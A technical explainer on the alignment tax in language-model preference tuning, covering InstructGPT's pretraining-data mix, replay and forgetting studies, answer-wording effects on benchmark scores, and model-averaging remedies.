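OpenAI used SQuADv2 and DROP to choose the pretraining coefficient and then reported the recovery on the same two tests. A setting picked for doing well on a test tends to look better there than elsewhere. The bias is probably small, since OpenAI tuned the coefficient on the 1.3B model, and the 175B model also recovered most of its losses on translation and QuAC, which Ouyang and colleagues don't list among the tuning sets.

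Contractors liked PPO-ptx answers about as much as plain PPO ones, except on prompts that customers had written for the original GPT-3 models, where the larger PPO-ptx models did slightly worse.

Truthfulness suffered more. On TruthfulQA, OpenAI's automatic judge rated the following percentages of the 175B models' answers as true:

| Prompt | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six solved questions | 28.4 | 75.5 | 71.2 |
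| Instruction to be careful | 57.0 | 87.9 | 81.5 |
| Both | 43.8 | 94.4 | 61.0 |

PPO-ptx lost two thirds of plain PPO's gain over GPT-3 when the prompt included both the instruction and the solved questions, but kept most of it with either one alone. The instruction tells the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it is completely certain, and such a reply can count as true without being informative. When only answers that were both true and informative are counted, PPO-ptx fell from 58.8% to 31.5% with the combined prompt but rose from 38.2% to 49.4% with the instruction alone.

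The automatic judge overstated the gains from PPO, so it may also overstate what PPO-ptx lost. But the human ratings also suggest a loss for the 1.3B PPO-ptx model, which did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size and was the one exception to the general improvement over GPT-3. On the automatic measure, that model lost nearly all of plain PPO's gain with every prompt. Web text repeats many of the popular misconceptions that TruthfulQA asks about, so more training on it could plausibly bring them back.

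Ouyang and colleagues warn that pretraining data can make undesirable behaviour more likely if the data contain it. They suggest filtering toxic text out of the mix or adding synthetic instructions. But their toxicity scores show no such effect. Without special instructions, the 175B models scored 0.231 (GPT-3), 0.228 (PPO) and 0.234 (PPO-ptx).

PPO-ptx returned the model's gender bias almost exactly to GPT-3's level. The Winogender test compares sentences that differ only in a pronoun, such as "he" or "she" for a mechanic, and measures how evenly the model divides its probability between them. A score of 1 means no preference. GPT-3 scored 0.735, plain PPO 0.618 and PPO-ptx 0.737. Returning to GPT-3's level was an improvement in this case, because plain PPO had made the model's preferences stronger.

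### Pretraining data in later recipes

Some early successors copied the method. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) adds a pretraining loss to PPO to reduce the alignment tax. Qwen's developers reported that the method works only with far more pretraining data than PPO data. They also found the coefficient on the pretraining loss hard to set, because a large one interfered with learning from the reward model and a small one barely reduced the tax.

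Most people who fine-tune an open model can't access its pretraining data. *Safe RLHF* (2023) kept the extra term but computed it on Alpaca, a public set of instructions with answers. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) does the same, for the same reason. Both papers still call the term "PTX", after pretraining, although it now retrains the model on the answers from supervised fine-tuning. This should help the model keep following instructions, but it does much less to protect abilities that the instruction set hardly covers, which may include translation.

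The clearest recent adaptation of this method is in Kimi K2, a large open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), its reinforcement learning objective includes a PTX loss computed on high-quality samples that the developers selected by hand. They wanted to keep the model from forgetting this material and from overfitting to the limited set of reinforcement learning tasks. They write that the loss substantially improves performance across a wider range of domains, but their account of the algorithm doesn't compare scores with and without it.

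Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers* covers models released up to June 2026, including DeepSeek V4, GLM-5 and Nemotron 3 Ultra, and its written summary mentions no pretraining mix for any of them. Several developers now train a separate specialist model for each field, such as mathematics or coding, and then train one general model to match the specialists' predictions on the general model's own answers. The summary is only weak evidence that these recipes leave out pretraining data, because it also omits the mix when describing InstructGPT, which did use one.

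Some developers replay post-training data instead of pretraining data. Jupiter-N was fine-tuned from Nemotron 3 Super, an open model that had already been through post-training. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes how the developers mixed their own fine-tuning data with text generated by the unmodified model and part of its original post-training data, which Nvidia had published.

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers something similar as a commercial service called Nova Forge. According to its announcement, customers can mix their own data with Amazon's at every stage of training. For supervised fine-tuning, AWS supplies examples from Nova's proprietary tuning data, so customers can protect the model's general abilities without owning that data.

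AWS News' *Building specialized AI without sacrificing intelligence* (2026) summarises a test of the service on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Fine-tuning Nova 2 Lite on one customer's data alone cut its accuracy from 75% to 47%. With 25% Nova data in the mix, accuracy was 74%, which recovered 96% of the loss. The mix also reduced the improvement on the customer's own task from 17 points of F1 to 12. These are a vendor's figures for its own product, and they concern supervised fine-tuning, not preference tuning.

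### Tests of the idea since InstructGPT

Public tests of OpenAI's exact recipe are scarce. When Hugging Face user BramVanroy asked whether anyone had repeated the comparison behind the 10% mix in supervised fine-tuning, someone replied that they knew of no public ablation (a test that removes one component to measure its effect). They suspected that the mix had become less important because developers of chat models care more about human ratings than about academic benchmarks. Researchers have studied the broader practice, usually called replay, in much more detail, though mostly in supervised training.

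A little replay can be enough there. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, ran 1,500 fine-tuning experiments at Apple on models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters. They used twelve types of text, from emails to legal documents, and measured forgetting by how much worse the model became at predicting its pretraining data. Their formula for the prediction loss after fine-tuning is

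L = L₀ + A × D^b / ((1 + B × p) × N)^a + E

L₀ is the loss before fine-tuning, D the number of distinct fine-tuning tokens, N the model size and p the share of pretraining data in the mix. The other letters are constants that the researchers fitted separately for each type of text. Forgetting increases with the amount of fine-tuning data and decreases with model size. Because p multiplies N, mixing in pretraining data has the same effect on forgetting as using a larger model. For scientific papers, B is 544 and a is 0.74, so a 1% share of pretraining data has the same effect as making the model 6.4 times as large, and shrinks the middle term to about a quarter. Bethune and colleagues conclude that 1% is enough to prevent forgetting, with almost no loss of performance on the new task.

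OpenAI needed far more pretraining data than Apple did. Even four pretraining passages for every answer often failed to keep the prediction loss steady. The experiments differ in too many ways to say why. For example, Apple's models learned to predict new text from a fixed dataset, whereas InstructGPT was trained to maximize a reward. Apple's team also measured only the prediction loss, and keeping that steady doesn't guarantee steady benchmark scores.

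Replay may also help with the new task. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) trained 150-million-parameter models on web text and then on a small amount of mathematics, code or instructions. Adding web text to the second stage improved performance on the new material. In the best case, the improvement matched what 1.87 times as much new material would have produced without replay. The benefit disappeared when the model had already seen most of the new material during pretraining.

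Kotha and Liang also tested Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion parameters, using substitutes for the original training data because Meta hasn't released it. Replay improved web navigation by up to 4.5% and question answering in Basque by 2%. They remark that people rarely use replay in supervised fine-tuning because they don't expect it to help with the target task. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) calls replay the most widely adopted defence against forgetting, but in a discussion of continued pretraining on specialist text, where replay is common.

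Results are less encouraging when researchers measure many abilities separately. *CapTrack* (2026) compares post-training on legal data with and without general replay data, using the same algorithms and training budget. The effect varied with the model, the ability and the algorithm, and in some cases replay increased forgetting. InstructGPT's recovery was also uneven, ranging from complete on HellaSwag to almost none on zero-shot DROP.

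Developers have also started to do the reverse, mixing instructions and answers into pretraining data. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that a model trained on its post-training data early retains the resulting skills better when it is fine-tuned again. Early exposure also raises benchmark scores. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares two versions of the same partly trained model, one that finished pretraining on natural text alone and one that finished with 7% instruction data. The second scored about 7 points higher on MMLU. Such a base model is a tougher baseline than GPT-3 was, because its pretraining already includes some of what used to come only with fine-tuning. For the same final score, the measured alignment tax would be about 7 points larger with the second version as the baseline.

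## Why benchmark scores fall: lost ability or changed answers

A model's score can fall after preference tuning for two reasons. Training may have overwritten an ability the model had, which researchers call forgetting, or the model may still reach the right answer but word it in a way that loses points. The difference matters to anyone deciding whether to use the tuned model. A person reading the answers might never notice a change in wording, and asking for a short answer may be enough to undo it. Forgetting affects everyone who needs the lost ability, whatever prompt they write.

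InstructGPT's losses on DROP, SQuADv2 and translation could have either cause, because the scores on all three depend on wording.

### Correct answers that lose points

Take the DROP question about a city's age groups, for which the reference answer is "25 to 44". Suppose a tuned model answers, "The age group with the second most people was 25 to 44." The scorer removes "the" twice, which leaves ten words, and three of them match the reference:

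precision = 3/10, recall = 3/3 = 1, token F1 = 2 × 0.3 × 1 / (0.3 + 1) = 0.46

Under plain token F1, the wrong answer "18 to 24" scores 0.33 because it shares the word "to" with the reference. A correct answer written as a full sentence scores only slightly higher.

An answer of n words that contains the whole reference of k words scores 2k / (n + k). A ten-word answer scores 0.46 if the reference has three words, but only 0.18 if the reference is a single number. On questions with one-word answers, a model that switches from bare answers to full sentences can lose most of its score even if all its answers are still correct.

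Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, measured how much a preference for long answers can lower benchmark scores. They trained an SFT model with PPO, but replaced the usual reward model with simple formulas. One rewarded length (the number of words divided by 100), another variety (the share of three-word sequences that occur only once), and another relevance (how similar the answer is to the question, according to a text-matching model). They multiplied these together in various combinations.

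In their full design, the reward for open-ended questions, such as how to make a good first impression, was the product of all three. For questions with a definite answer, such as how many films a series has, the reward depended on variety and on similarity to a reference answer, not on length.

Kim and Seo then tested each model on Super-NaturalInstructions (SuperNI), a collection of language tasks, and gave it no solved examples. They scored the answers with ROUGE-L, the word-overlap measure that OpenAI used for summaries. The win rate in the next table is how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to a comparison model's on a separate set of prompts.

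| Reward used in PPO | Win rate (%) | SuperNI score | Alignment tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 23.2 | 34.9 | 0 |
| Length | 24.1 | 7.4 | 27.5 |
| Length × variety | 41.6 | 13.1 | 21.8 |
| Length × variety × relevance | 41.5 | 22.6 | 12.3 |
| Full design | 37.2 | 34.9 | 0.0 |
| Full design, question types assigned at random | 34.8 | 28.4 | 6.5 |
| UltraRM-13B, a learned reward model | 34.1 | 28.8 | 6.1 |
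| StarlingRM-34B, a learned reward model | 44.0 | 17.3 | 17.6 |

Rewarding length on every question lowered scores by 12 to 28 points, depending on what else the reward included. Rewarding it only on open-ended questions did not lower scores, and the model still won far more comparisons than the SFT model. That looks more like a change in how the models answer than a loss of knowledge. Padding lowers ROUGE-L much as it lowers token F1, so padding one-word answers to eight or nine words would be enough to explain even the fall from 34.9 to 7.4, without any more mistakes.

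But nobody checked whether the long answers were right. The model trained on length alone drifted off topic. GPT-4 rated only 64.5% of its sentences relevant, against 88.2% for the SFT model, so some of its drop in score presumably reflects lost ability. The full design also gave the model practice at matching reference answers, which could have preserved its ability as well as keeping its answers short.

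The learned reward models are closer to what OpenAI used. StarlingRM-34B produced the highest win rate and a tax of 17.6 points. In a separate experiment on Anthropic's dialogue data, training with StarlingRM-34B raised the average answer length from 126 to 220 tokens. A reward model that favours detail can evidently make answers longer even when no one asked for longer answers.

### DROP with and without solved examples

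Solved examples offer a rough test of the two explanations. They show the model what form an answer should take, so they should remove much of a loss that comes from wording. They should do less for an ability that training has destroyed. Ouyang and colleagues tested their 175B models on DROP both ways:

| 175B model | Zero-shot F1 | Few-shot F1 | Gain from examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 27.53 | 35.27 | 7.74 |
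| SFT | 15.79 | 35.85 | 20.06 |
| PPO | 13.08 | 27.78 | 14.70 |

The SFT model catches up with GPT-3 once the prompt contains four solved passages. Four passages could hardly have retaught a model to count and compare, so most of the SFT model's loss probably came from the form of its answers. If it was right as often as GPT-3 but wrote seven or eight words where the reference answer has three, its score would fall by about the observed 43%.

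Plain PPO fits this explanation less well. It stayed behind GPT-3 on DROP even with examples, and on SQuADv2 and translation the examples hardly narrowed the gap. If wording were the whole problem, examples of the right wording should have closed more of the gap.

This doesn't prove that PPO destroyed the ability to read a passage, because PPO may instead have weakened the ability to copy the pattern of the examples, which base models also learn from pretraining. A model that ignores the examples and keeps writing full sentences would also continue to score lower. Mixing in pretraining text recovered most of the few-shot loss on DROP, but it could have done so by restoring either ability. Settling the question would require grading the answers for correctness, which OpenAI's published samples would allow on at least a small scale.

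In HellaSwag, the model writes nothing and is scored on which of the given continuations it assigns the highest probability. PPO still lowered the score by more than three points, and the wording of answers can't be the reason. Training a model to write like an assistant may make it slightly worse at predicting how ordinary web text continues, without reducing its knowledge of the world.

### How training overwrites an ability

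A language model uses the same parameters for many abilities, such as French and arithmetic. Each training step changes those parameters to improve the current objective. If that objective only concerns customers' requests in English, nothing counteracts a change that happens to damage translation. Over thousands of steps, such damage can add up. Researchers have studied this effect, called "catastrophic forgetting", in neural networks since the 1980s. Recent work on safety training, such as *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026), treats the alignment tax as an instance of it.

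The amount of forgetting depends heavily on where the training answers come from. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small chat model, on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. They trained dozens of copies with SFT and dozens with reinforcement learning, using a range of settings, then tested old abilities on HellaSwag, MMLU and four other benchmarks. The reinforcement learning had no KL penalty, and its reward depended only on whether the answer was correct.

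At the same level of success on the new task, reinforcement learning left the old scores almost unchanged, while SFT lowered them. The difference was largest in mathematics, where even small gains from SFT came with a steep fall in scores on other tasks.

To find out why, Shenfeld and colleagues studied a much smaller problem. They trained a simple network to recognise handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then fine-tuned it only to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even label counted as correct for any even digit. The network could therefore be right in many ways, some much closer to its original behaviour than others.

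Suppose that the network, shown a 4, gives probability 0.5 to the label "4", 0.1 to the label "8" and 0.4 to odd labels. Reinforcement learning rewards both even labels. The closest fully correct distribution keeps them in the same proportion, at 0.83 and 0.17, and its KL divergence from the original is ln(1/0.6) = 0.51. SFT needs specific labels, and if the training data happen to label every even digit "8", the network has to move all its probability to "8", at a KL divergence of ln(1/0.1) = 2.30. Both networks would be right every time, but the second would have changed far more.

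Shenfeld and colleagues found that this distance, measured as the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models on the new task, predicted forgetting well. In the small network, a simple curve fitted to the distance accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (an R² of 0.96), while the size of the change in the parameters accounted for 34 to 58%, depending on how they measured it. In the language models, the distance accounted for 71%. At a given distance, models forgot the same amount whether they were trained by SFT or by reinforcement learning. SFT on labels chosen to minimize the distance caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

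So reinforcement learning has no special protection against forgetting. It tends to stay close to the original model because it trains on the model's own current answers, which is called on-policy training. When Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry task, the two on-policy methods caused little forgetting and the two that used outside answers caused more. Whether a method also trained on wrong answers made little difference.

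*Retaining by Doing* reports the same pattern in larger models. Its SFT trained on answers from a 70-billion-parameter model, and its reinforcement learning again rewarded correct answers. The "drop" in the next table is the average fall, in points, on tasks not used in training.

| Model and training task | SFT: gain | SFT: drop elsewhere | Reinforcement learning: gain | Reinforcement learning: drop elsewhere |
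|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

The SFT losses are very large, but not all of them are losses of capability. The average includes two safety tests, and fine-tuning often makes a chat model less careful about harmful requests. The losses also depend heavily on the learning rate. In the researchers' tests, a rate ten times lower reduced forgetting, but the models also learned less of the new task.

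The training answers have to come from a recent version of the model. SFT on correct answers the model wrote before training began still caused severe forgetting. Collecting new answers from the model at the start of each pass through the data removed most of it.

The two papers disagree about the link between KL divergence and forgetting, which didn't always hold in the experiments in *Retaining by Doing*. That paper also describes an artificial case in which SFT forgets less than reinforcement learning. If a single bell curve represents everything the model does, it can't cover a new task without leaving the old one, and reinforcement learning moves it away slightly faster (a loss of 0.70 of the old overlap, against 0.64 for SFT). If one curve represents old knowledge and another the new task, reinforcement learning moves only the second and barely disturbs the first. The researchers think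 the two-curve case is closer to a real language model.

InstructGPT seems to contradict these findings. PPO also trains on the model's own answers, yet the 175B PPO model fell much further behind GPT-3 on SQuADv2 and translation than the SFT model did. The most likely reason is the difference in rewards. When only correctness is rewarded, training has little effect on a model that already answers correctly. A reward model trained on human rankings can always give a slightly higher score to a slightly different answer, so PPO can keep changing the model for as long as training lasts. The proof in *RL's Razor* covers only right-or-wrong rewards, and neither paper tested a reward based on human preferences, so their results are weak evidence of how much a model forgets under RLHF.

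Both papers also count any lower score on an old task as forgetting, whether or not the ability is gone. *Retaining by Doing* cites several studies in which the ability remained. In two of them, a little retraining restored behaviour that fine-tuning had apparently removed. Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan proposed in 2024 that a fine-tuned model often misidentifies the task and performs the new one instead of the old one, and they found that a carefully chosen prompt could bring the old ability back. This falls between the two explanations because the ability survives, but an ordinary prompt no longer elicits it, and the answer is wrong as well as differently worded.

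### The tax as an angle

*What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) proposes a geometric theory to predict when safety training will damage a capability. At each layer, a language model represents its input text as a list of several thousand numbers, or equivalently a point in a space with that many dimensions. Some concepts seem to correspond to directions in this space. For example, moving the point in one direction makes the model more likely to refuse a request.

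Young assumes that safety has such a direction, v, and that each capability has one too, c, along which the capability improves fastest. Both have length 1. Training shifts the model's representations by some amount δ, and the KL penalty limits the size of that shift to a budget B. The gain in safety is the part of the shift that lies along v, and the change in capability is the part that lies along c. If α is the angle between the two directions, the most safety one can gain for a given change in capability is

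ΔS = ΔC × cos α + sin α × √(B² − ΔC²)

Suppose the angle is 120 degrees and the budget is 1. Moving straight along the safety direction gains 1 unit of safety and loses 0.5 units of capability. A slightly different shift leaves capability unchanged and, by the formula, gains sin 120° = 0.87 units of safety. The developer can therefore remove the tax entirely by giving up 13% of the safety gain. At a right angle, the developer can get the full safety gain without losing any capability.

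Young defines the tax rate as the squared length of the safety direction's projection onto the space that all the capability directions span:

τ = ‖P v‖²

P is the projection. With a single capability, τ is cos² α, or 0.25 in the example. The largest safety gain that leaves every capability unchanged is B × √(1 − τ). *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses a training method that keeps only the part of each safety update that should leave general abilities unchanged, so Young counts it as a special case.

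The name "tax rate" is misleading because τ measures how closely safety and capability are linked, and squaring removes the sign. At an angle of 60 degrees, τ is also 0.25, but moving along the safety direction now *raises* the capability by 0.5. Young writes that any safety gain requires a capability loss when τ is 1. By the paper's own formulas, that is true only if the two directions are opposite. τ is also 1 when they coincide, in which case safety and capability rise together, an alignment bonus. Elsewhere in the paper, Young allows for a negative tax when a planned capability improvement also points towards safety.

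The theory also predicts that part of the tax rate shrinks as models grow. A model must fit many concepts into a limited number of dimensions, so unrelated directions overlap a little by accident. Young estimates this accidental part as m/d for m unrelated capabilities in d dimensions, if the directions are random. For 100 capabilities, that is about 10% in a model with 1,024 dimensions and 2.4% in one with 4,096. The rest comes from the tasks themselves and doesn't shrink. For example, persuasive and manipulative writing may draw on the same understanding of a reader, so suppressing one would weaken the other at any model size.

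A developer could test this by plotting the tax on each task against model size. OpenAI's zero-shot tax on DROP grew with model size instead, but that isn't a fair test because nobody knows how much training changed each model.

Young reports no new experiments, and several assumptions could fail. The formulas describe small shifts, but a long PPO run may make large ones. Treating safety as one direction is reasonable for refusals, but InstructGPT learned mostly to be helpful, which probably involves many directions.

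The theory also does not separate forgetting from changed wording, because it defines a capability by whatever measure the tester picks. If that measure gives higher scores to short answers, a shift towards longer ones will count as lost capability.

### A test with strict and tolerant scoring

*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (Yuan, 2026), a small experiment by an independent researcher, is the most direct attempt to separate the two explanations. Yuan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with about 4 billion parameters, to work with American company filings, first with SFT and then with a form of DPO. Yuan compared the final model with the SFT model, so the alignment tax here is only the drop in scores from the DPO stage.

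This version of DPO averages the log probability over an answer's tokens, so that length alone can't determine which answer scores higher. It also has an SFT term that keeps training the model on the preferred answers. Of the 647 preference pairs, 447 contrasted a full analysis of about 200 words with a shorter version from which GPT-4o-mini had removed figures and dates. In the other 200, the rejected answer called the wrong software tool.

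Yuan tested three tasks with 160 questions each:

- **Extraction:** read a passage and return the company's ticker symbol, the section of the filing and the date.
- **Tool calls:** write a correctly formatted request to a software tool.
- **Routing:** reply with one of five labels that describe the type of question.

The model had to write its answer in an exact format on all three. Yuan repeated the DPO training eight times with different random seeds.

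An ordinary significance test isn't enough to show that a score has not changed. It tests whether chance could explain a difference, and with few questions it often could, even if the model has become worse. Equivalence testing instead starts from the assumption that the true change is at least as large as some limit, which Yuan set at 5 points, or 8 of the 160 questions. To reject that assumption, the data must rule out a fall of 5 points or more and, in a separate test, a rise of 5 points or more. At the usual 5% error rate for each test, this means the whole 90% confidence interval must lie between −5 and +5.

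Yuan calculated one interval from the variation between training runs and another from the variation between questions. A task passed only if both intervals fell within the limits and at least seven of the eight runs did too.

| Task | SFT model | After DPO | Change | 90% interval, runs | 90% interval, questions | Within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 97.50 | 96.95 | −0.55 | −2.07 to +0.98 | −1.80 to +0.86 | Yes |
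| Tool calls | 98.75 | 95.23 | −3.52 | −4.56 to −2.47 | −5.31 to −1.95 | Not shown |
| Routing | 93.75 | 63.59 | −30.16 | −35.65 to −24.66 | −34.92 to −25.47 | No |

Tool calls narrowly missed the standard, since one interval extends to −5.31. Neither interval includes zero, so there was a small but real loss.

The extraction result depends on the scoring rule. About halfway through training, the same answers had an average accuracy of 0.616 under strict matching and 0.988 under Yuan's tolerant rule. Many of the answers that strict matching marked wrong gave the section as "1" where the reference had "Item 1", a difference the tolerant rule ignores. In the first run, this mismatch accounted for 69 of the 72 failures. It had mostly disappeared by the end of training, though it still affected about 9% of answers.

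Changed wording thus accounts for almost all of the apparent extraction loss. The strict score is still useful because it measures whether the output works unedited, which some developers care about more than whether the model understood the passage. For example, a program that looks up "Item 1" may fail when it receives "1".

Tolerant scoring recovers only part of the lost accuracy on the routing task. At the end of training, 10.6% of the answers weren't valid labels. Many of these were plausible labels invented from the question, such as "TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2". Another 25.8% were valid labels that were wrong. Even if every invalid answer had counted as correct, accuracy would have been 74%, almost 20 points below the SFT model. Invented labels were most common midway through training and then became rarer, while the share of valid but wrong labels kept growing.

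The model did get worse at giving the right answer on this task, but it may not have lost the ability permanently. Solved examples or a little retraining might restore its performance, as they have in other studies.

It is unclear why routing scores fell so much more than extraction scores. A lack of training examples doesn't explain it, since the preference pairs contained neither task and the SFT data included 130 routing examples but none in the extraction format. Yuan points out that routing requires a single label, a very different format from the long prose of most preferred answers. But at least half of the extraction questions concerned the same company and filing section as some preference pair, which may have helped the model on extraction. Three tasks are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

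The experiment has other limits. It covers one small model, and training changed only 0.034% of its parameters. The preference pairs were artificial and easy to tell apart. Yuan fixed the analysis plan before running six of the eight seeds, which guards against choosing a favourable test afterwards, but the plan's dates come from Yuan's own records. Yuan adopted the tolerant extraction rule in response to an early trial run, but settled it before the main experiment.

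The biggest gap is the lack of a run without the SFT term. During training, the model's average probability per token for rejected answers fell by a factor of about a million, while its probability for preferred answers hardly changed. That collapse could have caused the routing loss, but so could the SFT term, which was training the model to write 200-word analyses and may have made it worse at replying with a single label. Yuan leaves the cause open.

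## Ways to reduce the loss without the original training data

Developers who tune an open model usually can't use replay because they don't have its pretraining data. *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting* (2025) calls this the "data-oblivious" setting, in which the developer has only the pretrained model. It proposes giving more weight to training examples that are already easy for the pretrained model, which presumably require smaller changes to it.

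Bethune and colleagues describe replay as a regularizer, a term in the training objective that discourages unwanted change. Without the original data, a developer can use the old model to limit such change, either by keeping the new model's weights or answers close to the old model's or by mixing the two models after training. Two methods from 2026 instead change the training updates and the choice of preference data.

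### The OpenLLaMA experiments

The main open study of such remedies is *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, which Yong Lin, Hangyu Lin and colleagues published in 2023 and revised in 2024. They worked mostly with OpenLLaMA-3B, whose pretraining data is public, so they could compare replay with methods that don't need that data.

"Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF" first fine-tuned a model on ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that people had with ChatGPT and shared online. The researchers then tuned it on Anthropic's preference data about helpful and harmless answers, mainly with rejection sampling. In each round, the model wrote 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model picked the best answer to each prompt, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the chosen answers before starting the next round. They also ran experiments with PPO and DPO, and tested their main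 remedy on models built from Mistral-7B.

Lin and colleagues measured the alignment tax on three groups of benchmarks:

- **Common sense:** ARC (school science questions), RACE (English exams) and PIQA (everyday physics), all multiple choice.
- **Reading:** SQuAD and DROP, scored by F1.
- **Translation:** French to English, scored by BLEU.

As training went on and the reward rose, reading and translation scores kept falling. Common-sense scores rose at first and then fell, so the same run could raise or lower them depending on when it stopped.

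Lin and colleagues use the SFT model as their baseline. They describe this as similar to OpenAI's approach, but OpenAI's main comparison was with GPT-3 itself. Lin and colleagues' figures therefore leave out any loss from fine-tuning on ShareGPT, which could be large, as it was for OpenAI's SFT model on DROP. The reading and translation scores also depend on wording, so longer answers could explain part of the decline.

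### Eight remedies and their cost in reward

The team tried most remedies at several strengths:

| Remedy | How it works | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | Ends training before the last round | 2, 4, 6 or 8 of 10 rounds |
| Weight penalty | Charges for moving parameters away from their SFT values | Five strengths for absolute distance, five for squared distance |
| LoRA (low-rank adaptation) | Freezes the weights and trains small matrices that are added to them | Ranks (matrix sizes) from 16 to 512 |
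| Distillation | Charges for output probabilities that differ from the SFT model's | Three strengths |
| Moving average | Averages the weights during training | – |
| KL penalty, with PPO | Lowers the reward for answers that have become more probable than under the SFT model | 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 |
| Replay | Adds pretraining text | 0.25 to 4 times as much text as alignment data |
| Model averaging | Mixes the weights of the SFT model and the finished model | Shares from 0 to 1 |

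The remedies that work without pretraining data all reduced the tax, but they also lowered the reward. A fair comparison therefore measures how much benchmark performance each one preserves at a given reward. By that standard, model averaging beat nearly all the others. With PPO, a stronger KL penalty prevented some of the loss, but averaging offered a much better trade-off.

Model averaging takes one line of arithmetic:

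θ_avg = (1 − α) × θ_SFT + α × θ_RLHF

θ_SFT and θ_RLHF are the parameters before and after preference tuning, and α is the share of the tuned model. If a parameter was 0.50 before tuning and 0.60 afterwards, an α of 0.8 sets it to 0.58. Averaging needs no further training, so a developer can try ten values of α on a finished model and pick the best compromise. A new KL penalty or LoRA rank requires a new training run.

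Lin and colleagues recommend α = 0.2 and report that it reduces the tax without lowering alignment performance. By their formula, that model would be 80% SFT and 20% RLHF, and it would be surprising if it kept the full reward. The 0.2 may instead be the SFT model's share, so both α = 0.2 and α = 0.8 are worth trying.

### Why averaging may work

Lin and colleagues explain the result with a simplified classifier that recognises things by many weak features, such as an animal's shape or the texture of its fur. Each feature fails with probability p. A model that uses n features has an accuracy that rises with

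s = (1 − p) × √n

If two models for the same task each use n features and share n₀ of them, averaging the models multiplies s by √(2n / (n + n₀)). With 100 features each, s rises by 41% if they share none, by 15% if they share 50, and not at all if they share all 100. The increase comes from the averaged model using more features, which are unlikely to fail together. If the models are instead for two tasks with no answers in common, the extra features don't help and accuracy stays the same.

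Preference tuning and reading comprehension are different tasks, but both need good representations of words, which a network builds in its lower layers. The theory therefore predicts that averaging those layers will help most. To test this, the researchers divided OpenLLaMA's 26 layers into three blocks and averaged one block at a time, leaving the other two as they were after RLHF. Averaging only the lowest block (layers 1 to 8) raised both the reward and the benchmark scores. The same happened in models trained with DPO and PPO.

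That fits the prediction, but I doubt that the theory explains the whole effect. The RLHF model started as a copy of the SFT model, so the two probably share most of their features. If they share 90 of 100 features, the formula gives an increase of under 3%. Averaging may also work for a simpler reason. If the last part of the weight change adds little reward but does much of the damage, undoing it removes much of the damage and loses little reward.

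### Averaging each block separately

Because the blocks behaved so differently, Lin and colleagues developed a version called heterogeneous model averaging, which gives each block its own α:

1. Choose an overall average for the three values, such as 0.2.
2. Have the RLHF model answer training prompts, and take about 2,000 answers from the 5,000 with the highest reward.
3. Adjust the three values, keeping their average fixed, to make the mixed model as likely as possible to give those answers.

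Only three numbers need training, and fixing their average keeps the mix from drifting back to the RLHF model. Using six or nine blocks instead of three raised the reward but lowered reading scores, and the overall trade-off was slightly worse.

The paper gives most results as graphs, but gives exact scores for two public 7-billion-parameter chat models, Zephyr-7B-β (based on Mistral) and Zephyr-7B-Gemma, with an overall α of 0.2. The win rate is how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to those of a GPT-4 model on the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval 2.0.

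| Model | Win rate (%) | Reading (F1) | Common sense (accuracy) | Translation (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β | 8.10 | 37.47 | 66.34 | 36.55 |
| With block-by-block averaging | 9.32 | 38.93 | 66.55 | 37.23 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 11.3 | 41.15 | 66.3 | 38.09 |
| With block-by-block averaging | 11.5 | 42.45 | 66.4 | 38.71 |

All eight scores improved slightly. The larger gain in win rate is about ten prompts out of 805, which could be due to chance. The table doesn't include the models' scores before DPO, so it doesn't show what share of the tax averaging recovered. It also omits ordinary averaging with a single α, which is simpler and did almost as well in some of the graphs.

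The three block values are not fitted to any benchmark, which is a strength of the method. The researchers also tried AdaMerging, an earlier technique that fits a separate value for each layer to a chosen task. When they fitted it to reading comprehension, it hardly helped with common sense. They chose the recommended overall α of 0.2 partly from the benchmark results, but then used it on the Zephyr models without further tuning.

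### Why replay did worse than in InstructGPT

Replay beat model averaging on reading comprehension but did worse on common sense and translation, even with four times as much pretraining text as alignment data. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's success with PPO-ptx, but the two experiments differ in several ways:

| | InstructGPT | OpenLLaMA |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 1.3B, 6B and 175B | 3B |
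| Training method | PPO | Supervised training on high-reward answers |
| Pretraining text | About 2 million passages, at most about 4 billion tokens | Up to 1.6 billion tokens |
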